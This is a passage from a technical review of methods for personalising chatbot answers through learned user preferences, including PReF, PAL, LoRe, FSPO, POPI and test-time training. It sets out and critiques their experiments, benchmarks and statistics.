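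For the test on real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned their weights from the first 15, using base functions trained entirely on invented users. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them, without knowing that the purpose had changed. The adapted version had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. (The paper's abstract mentions 10 answers per user, but the volunteers gave 15.)

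This is evidence that a few choices can improve a chatbot's answers for the person who made them. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting to each individual, because the volunteers never compared their own version with one adapted to the average volunteer or to somebody else. If most of them liked shorter answers, they might have preferred a single version that shortened everybody's answers nearly as often. When Kirk and colleagues compared individual with pooled tuning in PRISM-X, individual tuning added only a little.

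Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for their ideal chatbot. Following the instructions gave a 61.9% win rate over unpersonalised answers, while PReF reached 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But AI judges stood in for the participants, and PReF's training labels came from the same kind of simulation, which probably gave it an advantage.

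### Choosing which questions to ask

Few people want to answer 40 questions before using a chatbot, so the developer should ask the ones that reveal the most about each user. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way reveals little. If half of all customers would pick the sleep plan and half the single sentence, and each is sure of their choice, the answer provides one bit of information. If 95% would pick the plan, it provides only about 0.29 bits on average.

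VPL uses this idea to select a whole set of questions in advance, looking for the set whose answers should reveal most about $z$. In simulated navigation, robots did as well with these questions as with twice as many random ones. Poddar and colleagues didn't try this with language models.

PReF chooses one question at a time, taking the earlier answers into account. Let $d$ be the difference between two responses' scores on the base functions. The method picks the pair with the largest

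$$\sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top} + cI$$

where the sum runs over the questions so far, $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first response in question $s$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $c$ is the penalty on large weights. $H$ measures how much the earlier questions have revealed about each quality.

Suppose a customer has answered four questions, each comparing two responses that differ by one point on the first base function and not at all on the second. If each choice was close to 50–50 and $c$ is 1, $H$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another question of the same kind has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, while a question whose responses differ by one point on only the second function has an uncertainty of 1. PReF therefore asks about the second function next. It can write two new responses that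 differ in the required way, so it doesn't need to find a suitable pair in a dataset.

With this method, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. This result comes from tests with simulated users, who don't get bored and always know what they want. Real people may find the most informative comparisons strange, particularly if the chatbot has exaggerated a difference to make it easier to measure.

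### PAL, LoRe and named attributes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of shared prototypes. The mixture weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a customer might be 70% of one prototype and 30% of another. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in the space of embeddings. Mixing the prototypes gives the user's own ideal point $a_u$, and a response scores higher the closer it lies:

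$$r_u(x,y) = -\,\big\| f(x,y) - f(a_u) \big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is a learned map that all users share. An ideal point can represent someone who likes answers of medium length. PReF could do this only if one of its base functions peaked at medium length, because a positive weight on length itself always favours the longer answer. In PAL's other version, each prototype is a function that takes a prompt and returns a direction, so a user's preferences can change with the prompt.

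Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, where most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. After seeing ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted their other choices correctly 92% of the time. A personalised form of DPO was correct only 55% of the time, although it did nearly as well as PAL on users in its training data. The test is easy because users differ only in the length they want.

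*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes a weighted sum of base functions, as PReF does, but its weights follow PAL's rule. Nobody can have a negative weight for detail, so one of the base functions has to reward brevity for the customers who want it. In the simplest version, the only shared part that needs training is one linear layer on top of an existing reward model.

Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 643 PRISM participants and tested it on another 643, with about four labelled examples from each person. It correctly predicted 71.0% of the new participants' choices. An ordinary reward model scored 61.0%, PAL 59.0% and VPL 58.2%. VPL and PAL hardly improved with more examples, because their vectors barely changed. For VPL, this resembles the collapse that Kim and Kim later described.

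A ten-point gain from four examples is surprisingly large. If everyone had the same weights, this version of LoRe would reduce to an ordinary linear reward model, so the gain should come from the individual weights. But Eldagla and colleagues tested this more directly and found no benefit from individual fitting on PRISM. LoRe's lead was also smaller with 20 real annotators of Reddit summaries who were not among the training users. It was about six points when the shared part was trained on 100 examples per training user and fell to 2.4 points with 150, mostly because the ordinary model improved.

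Other methods start with named attributes. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user by a target between 0 and 1 for each attribute. A language model, given a few examples in its prompt, compares the available responses and scores each one on every attribute. The method then picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's targets. If a user's targets are 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for formality, a response that scores 0.8 and 0.3 beats one that scores 0.3 and 0.1. The scores don't depend on the user, so the method can reuse them for any targets. However, in its tests, the targets are given and an answer counts as correct if its attribute labels are closest to them, so the tests don't show that the attributes capture what real users want.

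*FaST* (2025) also uses readable features, such as how practical, abstract or emotionally engaging a response is. A customer could read and correct such a description. But a preference that these features don't cover can't affect the result, whereas PReF and LoRe can in principle learn it from people's choices.

| Method | What describes the user | How it scores a response |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | A vector from an encoder | A neural network combines the vector with the response |
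| PReF | Weights, positive or negative | A weighted sum of base functions |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to one | A weighted sum of base functions |
| PAL | A mixture of prototypes | Closeness to an ideal point, or fit with a direction |
| Named attributes | A target for each attribute | Closeness to the targets |

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers tend to find that their own method performs best. PAL scored 92% on Reddit summaries in its own paper, but 59% in LoRe's test on PRISM and 56–61% in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, where PReF reached 77–85% and VPL 78–80%. Studies by people who aren't promoting one of the methods are therefore more useful.

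In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight approaches, including VPL and GPO, on three datasets. The results depended heavily on how much the users disagreed. In one synthetic dataset, built around opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods. Among five real annotators of Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods did about equally well. A majority vote already matched each annotator's choices 81–87% of the time, so there was little left to personalise.

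Training a separate reward model for each user beat VPL and most of the other methods on the two synthetic datasets. The only method that did better, by up to 6%, learned a vector for each user alongside a shared reward model. But separate models need a great deal of data from every user. For new users with 30 to 300 preference pairs, GPO worked best and came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on far more data. However, these new users were simulated by reward models, so their choices were perfectly consistent.

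One of the simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed for this user, a separate model worked well, and the method with the best average accuracy succeeded only partly. A user vector can therefore raise average accuracy while still making predictions for an unusual user too close to the majority's preferences.

Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did both well and trained it further on individual users' choices. After training on the two synthetic datasets, its accuracy on a standard test of those abilities fell by up to 20%, but after training on the Reddit data it barely changed. They measured this loss only in separate reward models, where training can alter everything the model has learned, and not in VPL, PReF or LoRe. Methods that learn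 only a few weights per user have less room to do damage, but they can still be unsafe. If one of PReF's base functions happened to track harmlessness, a user with a negative weight on it would get higher scores for harmful answers. A developer could prevent this by keeping safety outside the personal part of the score.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the first set of responses 4.8–4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria, and the second set 1.4–1.5. The highest accuracy in any subject at picking the response that met the criteria was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on lifestyle questions without any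 information about the user. When it also received the person's criteria and profile, it was right 98–99% of the time.

The large gap shows that the choices are clear to a judge who knows what the user wants. But the model could have earned part of its 76% score without working out people's tastes. The rejected responses were somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3–4.6 against 4.9–5.0, and simple programs that looked only at writing style picked the preferred response 61–65% of the time. The best model had also written the responses, which may have helped it.

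With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL scored 58–67% across the three subjects and PAL scored 49–51%. Adding a profile of the user's past questions raised VPL to 63–71% and PAL to 52–57%. With a smaller Llama model, VPL with profiles scored 56–57%, well below an ordinary reward model's 68–69%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the original methods work, because Ma and colleagues didn't test the step that turns a user's choices into a vector. The benchmark has one question per user and no earlier preference pairs, so they had to give VPL and PAL a written profile instead.

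The benchmark also includes needs specific to each question, which a short vector can hardly represent. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. Fixed weights for detail and formality can't represent that, although they may still help with the answer's tone. Ma and colleagues did better by training a model to predict the criteria for each question from the person's history.

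A reward model that predicts users' preferences more accurately doesn't always lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among a small language model's responses, and then to train it. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark produced the second-best answers both ways. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was only 0.26 when choosing responses and 0.37 after training, although two earlier benchmarks had weaker correlations.

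### Can the numbers be read as values or social groups?

Developers can't safely read the learned dimensions as values or social groups, partly because different dimensions can predict the same choices. Suppose a developer replaces the two base functions in the sleep example with their sum and their difference. The plan's scores change from (0.9, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.7), and the sentence's from (0.3, 0.8) to (1.1, −0.5). If the customer's weights change from (2, −1) to (0.5, 1.5), the totals are still 1.6 and −0.2. The customer dislikes the second quality in the first description but has no dislikes in the new one. Both descriptions predict the same choices, and the same conversion works for every other user, so developers can't tell from the choices which description is right. PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't identify the right one either, because rotating the dimensions leaves the overall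 size of the weights unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues did find some readable patterns when they gave GPT-4 the responses with the highest and lowest scores on each dimension and asked it for a label. The labels were mostly about style, such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. But the researchers had given their invented users preferences of this kind, so the method recovered differences they had built in. The neat clusters in VPL's vectors likewise match the types of user that Poddar and colleagues created, and a real population may have no such clusters.

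None of these methods needs to know a user's age, religion or country. A developer could find out whether people with similar vectors are mostly young or mostly Brazilian only by comparing the vectors with separate information about the users. Even then, the vectors would describe only which answers people chose, and two people can choose the same answer for different reasons. One user may prefer a cautious reply about medicine out of respect for doctors, and another because it is shorter.

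## Few-shot preference optimisation: how the model is trained

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) puts some of a user's preference pairs in the prompt as text and trains the language model itself to write the answer that this user would prefer. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *FSPO*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. By contrast, VPL, PReF and similar methods turn a user's choices into a few numbers, which a reward model uses to score responses.

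### What the prompt contains

Suppose the customer who wanted a single sentence about sleep has already made four choices:

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I descale a kettle? | Boil equal parts of water and vinegar in it, wait half an hour and rinse. | A guide in seven steps, with products to buy |
| Which houseplant is hardest to kill? | A snake plant. | A comparison of five plants |
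| What can I cook with eggs? | An omelette with whatever vegetables you have. | Three recipes with shopping lists |
| How do I stop my glasses fogging up? | Wash them in soapy water and let them dry. | An explanation of condensation, then six remedies |

The prompt lists these four pairs with their labels, followed by the new question, "How can I sleep better?" The model should then answer in one sentence. The customer who wanted a plan might have made the opposite choice every time, in which case their prompt would differ only in the labels.

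Developers can give a prompt like this to any chatbot, but an ordinary model may use it poorly. FSPO trains the model on thousands of such prompts.

### The training loop

FSPO is a form of meta-learning that treats each user as a separate task. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training user at random.
2. Draw a few of that user's preference pairs, such as four or eight, and put them in the prompt with their labels.
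3. Draw another of the user's pairs and add its question to the prompt, but not its label.
4. Calculate how probable the model makes each of the two responses to that question, and compare these probabilities with the reference model's.
5. Adjust the model to make the response that the user chose more probable relative to the other.

When the same user comes up again, the method draws a new set of examples. Written as an objective, this is

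$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D_u}\Big[\mathcal{L}_\theta\big(x,y_c,y_r \mid S\big)\Big]$$

where $u$ is a user, $D_u$ is that user's set of preference pairs, $S$ is the examples in the prompt, and $(x,y_c,y_r)$ is the held-out pair. If $S$ were always empty, this would be ordinary preference training, and everyone who asked the same question would get an answer from the same policy.

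The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be the DPO loss or that of a close relative, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let $x_S$ be the question with the examples in front of it. IPO calculates the same margin between the two responses as DPO,

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x_S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x_S)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x_S)}$$

but penalises its distance from a fixed target:

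$$\mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target margin is 5. Margins of 3 and 7 both give a loss of $(3-5)^2 = (7-5)^2 = 4$, so the next update would reduce a margin of 7. DPO has no target margin. With the same $\beta$, its loss is 0.55 at a margin of 3, 0.47 at 5 and 0.40 at 7, and it keeps falling as the margin widens. This matters for personal data because a user typically labels each pair once, so no disagreement among labellers limits how far apart DPO pushes the two responses.

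Singh and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and recommend 0.005, which makes the target margin 100. The margin is summed over every token, so the change per token can be modest. If both responses have 300 tokens, the model can reach 100 by making each token of the chosen response about 18% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 15% less probable.

Training has two stages. The first raises the probability of the chosen responses, with the user's examples in the prompt. The second starts from the resulting model and applies IPO.

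### New customers

The model needs no retraining for a new customer, because its parameters are the same for everyone and everything personal is in the prompt. The customer makes a few choices, and the service puts them before each new question. If the customer's tastes change, the service can replace the old choices with new ones. GPO also adapts to new examples in this way, but it uses a separate module to predict opinions, whereas FSPO's model writes the answer.

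The training data need a code for each rater, but not a name, age or country. The code lets developers take the examples and the held-out pair from the same person. If they mixed up the raters, the examples would be little help in predicting the held-out choice, and the model would learn to ignore them. Each rater must also have made at least nine choices, eight for the examples and one for the held-out pair.

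Each label has two possible values, so $N$ labels on the same $N$ pairs can distinguish at most $2^N$ groups of users, which is 16 for four pairs and 256 for eight. Two users with the same labels have identical prompts, however much they differ in other ways. The actual number of groups is usually lower. If 95% of users choose the same response in each of the eight pairs, the labels carry at most about 2.3 bits of information, enough to separate about five equally common types of user.

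Singh and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. Surveys or chat histories could describe a user in more detail, but the researchers expect the narrower description to help a model trained on invented users work for real ones. This is plausible, since a real person's eight choices look much like an invented person's, while real chat histories probably wouldn't look much like invented ones.

### Writing a description of the user first

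FSPO has an optional step that Singh and colleagues call user description rationalisation. The model first writes a description of the user from the example pairs, then answers the question with both the pairs and the description in its prompt.

To train this step, the developer has the model write two descriptions of a training user and compares them with the user's true description. The one closer in meaning becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one, and the model learns from this pair with the same loss as before. The developer therefore needs a true description of every training user, not just a code for each rater. Invented users come with a description, but few real raters do. New customers don't have to supply one.

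Singh and colleagues give an example of what this step can recover. The true description was of a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a travel blog, likes spontaneous adventures and dark humour, and enjoys meeting people at events. From her choices, the model described someone who values human connection, personal growth and experiences over possessions. That is broadly right, but the model left out the travel blog and added a concern for environmental sustainability that wasn't in the true description. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens and conservation work, but nothing that would use her writing or travels.

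Example pairs make every prompt longer, so a service could write the description once, store it and use it instead. Customers could also read it and correct mistakes, which they can't do with VPL's vectors.

### SynthesizeMe: testing explanations against a person's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a description of a user helps predict that user's choices, since a description can resemble a user and still be little help in choosing an answer. The method doesn't need true descriptions of users or change the language model's parameters.

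The model reads one of the user's questions and the two responses, guesses which response the user preferred, and explains why. The method discards every explanation that came with a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the user's other choices. The model then writes a short persona from these explanations. The method runs ten more trials with the persona in the prompt to select the most informative example pairs.

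The finished prompt contains the persona and the selected pairs. An AI judge uses it to predict which of two responses the user would prefer. A chatbot would still have to write several responses for the judge to choose from.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. They made the test hard by keeping only questions that seemed to invite personal answers and pairs on which five AI judges tended to disagree. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. Most of the gain seems to have come from the selected examples. Accuracy was 62.0% and 57.8% with the examples alone, but 53.7% and 53.8% with the persona alone, slightly below a judge with no information about the user. Personas helped a smaller judge more, once it used instructions for writing them that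 a larger model had helped refine.

An ordinary reward model, trained on the two datasets' pooled preferences with no personalisation, did better than any of these judges. It scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these figures by less than a point, well within the margin of error. As in PRISM-X, most of the benefit came from learning what these users liked as a group.

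The personas were also only loosely tied to individuals. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. An AI judge compared these statements with the personas from the 70B model and found a strong match for 56% of participants' own personas, but also for about 47% of somebody else's.

### POPI: training the summary to be useful

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a language model to write better summaries. A summariser turns a user's preference pairs into a short text, $z$, and a second model, the generator, answers questions with $z$ in its prompt. In the first stage of training, the generator stays fixed. The summariser writes eight candidate summaries of the same user, and each receives a reward equal to minus the following loss on one of that user's preference pairs:

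$$\ell = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss, except that the reference model doesn't receive the summary. The loss therefore measures how far the summary moves the generator towards the response the user chose. If a summary has no effect, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning makes the better summaries in each group of eight more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original summariser. An optional second stage trains the generator to make better use of the summaries.

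Chen and colleagues tested POPI on three of the collections of invented users from Singh and colleagues. ELIX covers explanations for people with different levels of education, Review covers reviews of films and other media, and Roleplay covers general questions from people with varied backgrounds and interests. The table gives win rates in per cent against the original three-billion-parameter Llama model given no information about the user. GPT-4o judged the responses with access to each user's true description.

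| What the generator received | Generator training | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | None | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary summary | None | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| POPI summary | None | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| Preference pairs | DPO | 56.1 | 89.5 | 38.7 |
| POPI summary | DPO | 64.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |

POPI's summaries also make prompts much shorter. On ELIX, the preference pairs added about 3,175 tokens to each prompt, while an ordinary summary added 536 and a POPI summary added 53. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because telling the untrained summariser to be brief left its win rate at 47.5%. The trained summariser's summaries were more specific. One specified "child-centric language and simple definitions" for a child, and another specified technical accuracy and jargon for an expert.

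The fourth row is a stand-in for FSPO, and probably a weak one. Singh and colleagues trained FSPO on a much larger set of examples and report 82.6% on Roleplay. The Roleplay summaries are also less convincing than the scores. For a Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability, POPI produced a few sentences about being able to answer questions on health, technology and travel, which describe a chatbot and contain nothing about the engineer. If many summaries are like this, some of the improvement on Roleplay must have come from something other than personalisation.

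Because the summaries are ordinary text, a service can use them with another company's model. Chen and colleagues tried them on eight other models without further training. The average win rate was 71% on ELIX and 80% on Review, compared with 63% on both for the original pairs. On Roleplay the average was only 53%, and the rate with Claude 4 Sonnet was 38%. Two of the more capable models, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did slightly to moderately better on ELIX with the original pairs than with the summaries, so summarising may help weaker models most.

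Summaries can also lose useful information. On AlignX, a collection of forum discussions with more varied user histories, a generator trained on the full histories predicted 74.6% of preferences correctly in the mixed test. With POPI summaries, accuracy was 71.1%, though the prompts were about a ninth as long.

### Does the model use the labels?

In the kettle example, the prompts for the two customers differ only in their labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models given such examples use the labels. They took cases that the models had predicted correctly and swapped enough labels in the prompt to make the opposite prediction correct, leaving the responses unchanged. A model that used the labels correctly would have changed its prediction each time, but on average the models did so in only 14% of cases.

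The models made some use of the examples. On one benchmark, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new questions was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It slightly increased the share of changed predictions on one benchmark but cut it from 21% to 8% on another.

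This is a serious concern for FSPO, which depends on the model learning what the labels mean. But the tests used reward models with only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and two of the three benchmarks had just two or four simulated users. Meta-learning needs many users, since a model trained on two users can do well on the training data without learning to infer a new person's preferences.

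Chen and colleagues' results on Review also suggest that the problem isn't inherent to putting examples in a prompt. The invented users in Review differ in whether they want positive or negative reviews, or short or long ones. For users who weren't in its training data, the model trained with pairs in its prompt moved towards the preferred response 95% of the time, which would be hard to do without using the labels. However, these tastes are very simple, and a model that uses the labels correctly on Review could still fail to use them when the answers are long and cover many subjects.

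### Training at test time

Wang and colleagues propose building the labels directly into the calculation. Their method uses test-time training, which means changing some of a model's parameters while the model is in use. It changes one weight matrix, $W$, in every sixth layer of a reward model.

For each of a customer's preference pairs, the reward model processes the two responses separately and records its internal numbers at the end of each, $k_c$ for the chosen response and $k_r$ for the rejected one. It then updates the matrix:

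$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_c - k_r)^{\top}$$

The vector $v$ comes from the layer that produces the final score and points towards higher scores, while $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the customer asks a new question, the score of a response with internal numbers $k$ changes in proportion to $(k_c - k_r)\cdot k$. This raises the scores of responses similar to the ones the customer chose and lowers the scores of responses similar to the rejected ones.

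Suppose there were only two internal numbers, one for detail and one for brevity, and the customer chose a response at (0, 1) over one at (1, 0). A new response at (0.2, 0.9) gets an adjustment proportional to $-0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7$, and one at (0.9, 0.2) gets $-0.7$. Swapping the label on the original pair swaps the two adjustments. Wang and colleagues prove that in a simplified single-layer model, reversing every label exactly reverses the adjustment. The prediction may still stay the same if the reward model strongly favoured one response to begin with, but in their test the prediction changed 78% of the time.

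The reward model learns to use these updates through a loop much like FSPO's. It updates the matrix from some of a user's pairs, predicts the user's choice in another pair, and learns from the error.

The tests gave each method four example pairs. Two benchmarks use simulated users like those in the VPL tests, who each care about only one quality. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user's preferences are a different mixture of ten existing reward models, and the test includes 20 users who weren't in the training data. These are the shares of choices that a 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted correctly, in per cent:

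| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuning a few parameters for each user | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Results with a one-billion-parameter Llama model were similar. Across both models, test-time training beat putting examples in the prompt by between 3.5 and 23 points. The largest gains came on a benchmark with only two types of user, the same two in training and testing. On the other benchmarks, even the best method was wrong more than a third of the time. All the users were simulated, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with real people, whose choices are less consistent.

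Each batch of 32 predictions took between 2.4 and 4.7 seconds, or roughly a tenth of a second per prediction. That was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the examples in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process them again with each new response. It was also six to ten times as fast as fine-tuning the whole reward model for each user, but in that comparison the fine-tuning was repeated before every prediction. A real service could fine-tune once per user and reuse the resulting model for many questions.

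Storing the result for each customer should take little space, because every update to a given matrix uses the same $v$. The service needs to keep only the sum of the differences $k_c - k_r$ for each adapted layer, rather than a whole matrix. But it must be able to change the model's internal parameters, which rules out models available only through another company's interface. The method also only scores responses, so to personalise a chatbot's answer, the service would have to generate several candidates and score each one, while FSPO generates a single personalised answer directly.

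## Few-shot preference optimisation: synthetic users and the test on real people

FSPO learns from many users, each of whom has made at least nine choices. Singh and colleagues knew of no public collection of real people's choices that was large enough and good enough, so they had language models invent the users, write the responses and choose between the responses. This gave them about 1.378 million labelled preference pairs, roughly 994,000 for training and development and the rest for testing.

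The approach comes from robotics. Engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties, hoping that the real world will be like one more variation. Here each synthetic user corresponds to one simulated world. The users need to differ enough to cover real people's tastes, but each user's own tastes need to be consistent, because otherwise eight of their choices wouldn't help predict the ninth.

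### One invented user, from three traits to a label

Roleplay, the collection behind the study with real people, contains 1,500 synthetic users. A language model wrote 30 short descriptions for each combination of age, gender and location. One describes a 22-year-old woman from Asia who takes part in local festivals, often in traditional dress, and tells stories about her family's heritage.

GPT-4o wrote the questions. Anyone might ask some of them, while others relate to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. Suppose the question is how to start a career in digital marketing. A model that simply answers it ten times will write nearly the same thing each time. Singh and colleagues measured this on 100 questions, using a similarity score on which identical answers get 1:

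| How the ten answers were written | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One small Llama model, little randomness | 0.96 |
| The same model, more randomness | 0.94 |
| The same model, answering for randomly chosen personas | 0.81 |
| The same model, answering from different viewpoints | 0.78 |
| Several models, answering from different viewpoints | 0.71 |

For the last two rows, a model first listed several viewpoints on the question, and each answer then had to follow one of them. On digital marketing, one answer recommends hands-on work for small businesses and non-profits, and another recommends building a website or blog to show to employers.

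The woman's description doesn't settle which answer she would prefer. If a language model guessed every time, an invented user might choose vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. GPT-4o therefore chooses a response based on the description or, if the description is too vague, picks one at random and adds a detail that would lead a later judge to the same choice. In this case, it added a sentence about preferring hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities. The process repeats with more questions, and a language model then relabels the user's pairs using the finished description.

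To check whether this made the labels more consistent, Singh and colleagues asked GPT-4o for each label ten times and calculated the entropy,

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the ten answers that chose the first response. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and about 0.69 nats if they split evenly. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single pair, that is like going from a 66–34 split, not far from a coin toss, to a 97–3 split.

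Language models can also favour a response because of its position in the pair, so Singh and colleagues show the labelling model every pair in both orders and drop the pair if the model's choice changes. They also regenerate the data if two users' labels differ too often, since meta-learning works only if what is learned from one user helps with another. In the finished collection, some users disagree a lot and others only a little.

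All this makes the synthetic users easier to learn from than real people. Some PRISM participants gave the same reply very different ratings on different occasions, but the pipeline would remove such users or revise their descriptions to make them consistent.

### Three tests with an AI judge

Singh and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each of the three collections that also appeared in the POPI experiments. In Reviews, each user has one taste, such as liking short or negative reviews, and a harder version combines two in users the model hasn't seen. ELIX, named after the internet forum "Explain Like I'm 5", has an easy version with five levels of education, from elementary school to expert, and a hard version with 550 users who know more about some subjects than others. The Roleplay test uses new users as well as new questions. (The paper at one point calls the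 1,500 Roleplay users real, but they are all invented.)

The table gives win rates in per cent against the same Llama model with no information about the user. GPT-4o judged the responses and saw each user's true description. A dash means Singh and colleagues report no result.

| Method | Reviews, one taste | Reviews, two tastes | ELIX, easy | ELIX, hard | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 69.1 | 59.1 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 63.2 |
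| Examples in the prompt, supervised training | 65.6 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| VPL | – | – | – | – | 67.3 |
| IPO without personalisation | – | – | – | – | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 80.4 | 73.6 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written user description | 92.3 | 84.6 | – | – | 90.3 |
| True description in the prompt, no training | – | – | – | – | 90.9 |

FSPO beats every baseline that works from the same examples, and writing a description of the user first adds another 8 to 12 points. The most informative row is IPO without personalisation. That model was trained on everyone's pooled choices and uses the same policy for all users, yet it beats the untrained model 72.4% of the time, more often than VPL or the two methods that put examples in the prompt. About two thirds of FSPO's lead over the untrained model can therefore be achieved without knowing anything about the user. If the win rates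 followed the Bradley–Terry model, FSPO would beat IPO in about 64% of direct comparisons, which is a real advantage but much smaller than its 82.6% win rate against the untrained model.

On Roleplay, FSPO also needed more than four examples to beat IPO, the model that ignored the user. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight.

The 90.3% does not establish that the model in effect recovers the true description, although Singh and colleagues draw that conclusion by treating the true description as an upper limit. The model given the true description had no preference training, which adds over 20 points on its own, so a trained model with that description might do better still. The written descriptions can also be quite inaccurate, as the travel blogger's was in the previous section.

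The order check also inflates the win rates somewhat, because Singh and colleagues apply it in testing and discard comparisons in which the judge's choice changes with the order. Suppose a method clearly wins 50 comparisons out of 100, clearly loses 20, and the other 30 are too close for a consistent verdict. Its win rate is 71% without the close comparisons and 65% if each counts as half a win. Other details of the setup matter too, since in the POPI experiments an untrained Llama model of the same size with preference pairs in its prompt won fewer than half of its comparisons on ELIX and Roleplay.

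### The study with 50 people

For the test on real people, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants through Prolific, split evenly by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. For each of 11 new questions, they then compared a response that FSPO had adapted to their earlier choices with one from a baseline, with the two responses shown in random order. FSPO won 68.2% of its comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a supervised model, which had learned to imitate responses written from different viewpoints.

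These results are encouraging for a model trained only on invented users. To make the comparison fair, Singh and colleagues asked the base model for about 250 words, FSPO's average, in plain paragraphs, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two responses. This stops FSPO from winning merely by writing more, but it also leaves out of the test some of the preferences that a service would most like to learn. The customer who wanted one sentence about sleep and the customer who wanted a plan with headings would both have got about 250 words of plain paragraphs.

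The main weakness is that nobody compared FSPO with preference training that doesn't personalise. The AI judge preferred a model trained that way to the base model 72.4% of the time, and people preferred FSPO to the base model 68.2% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable because the judges differ, but ordinary preference training could plausibly explain most of FSPO's lead over the base model. The comparison with the supervised model doesn't settle this, because that model learned from example responses and not from choices between them. Showing each participant some responses that FSPO had adapted to somebody else would have been an easy way to test whether personalisation mattered. PRISM-X compared individual with pooled tuning, using a different method, and people chose the individual version only slightly more often.

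The significance test also exaggerates the precision of the results. Singh and colleagues report a single p-value of about six in a billion, without saying which comparison it belongs to. It comes from a binomial test, which treats every answer as a separate coin toss. But 50 people gave 11 answers each, and someone who likes FSPO's style once will probably like it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's answers, $n$ answers in groups of $m$ are worth only

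$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

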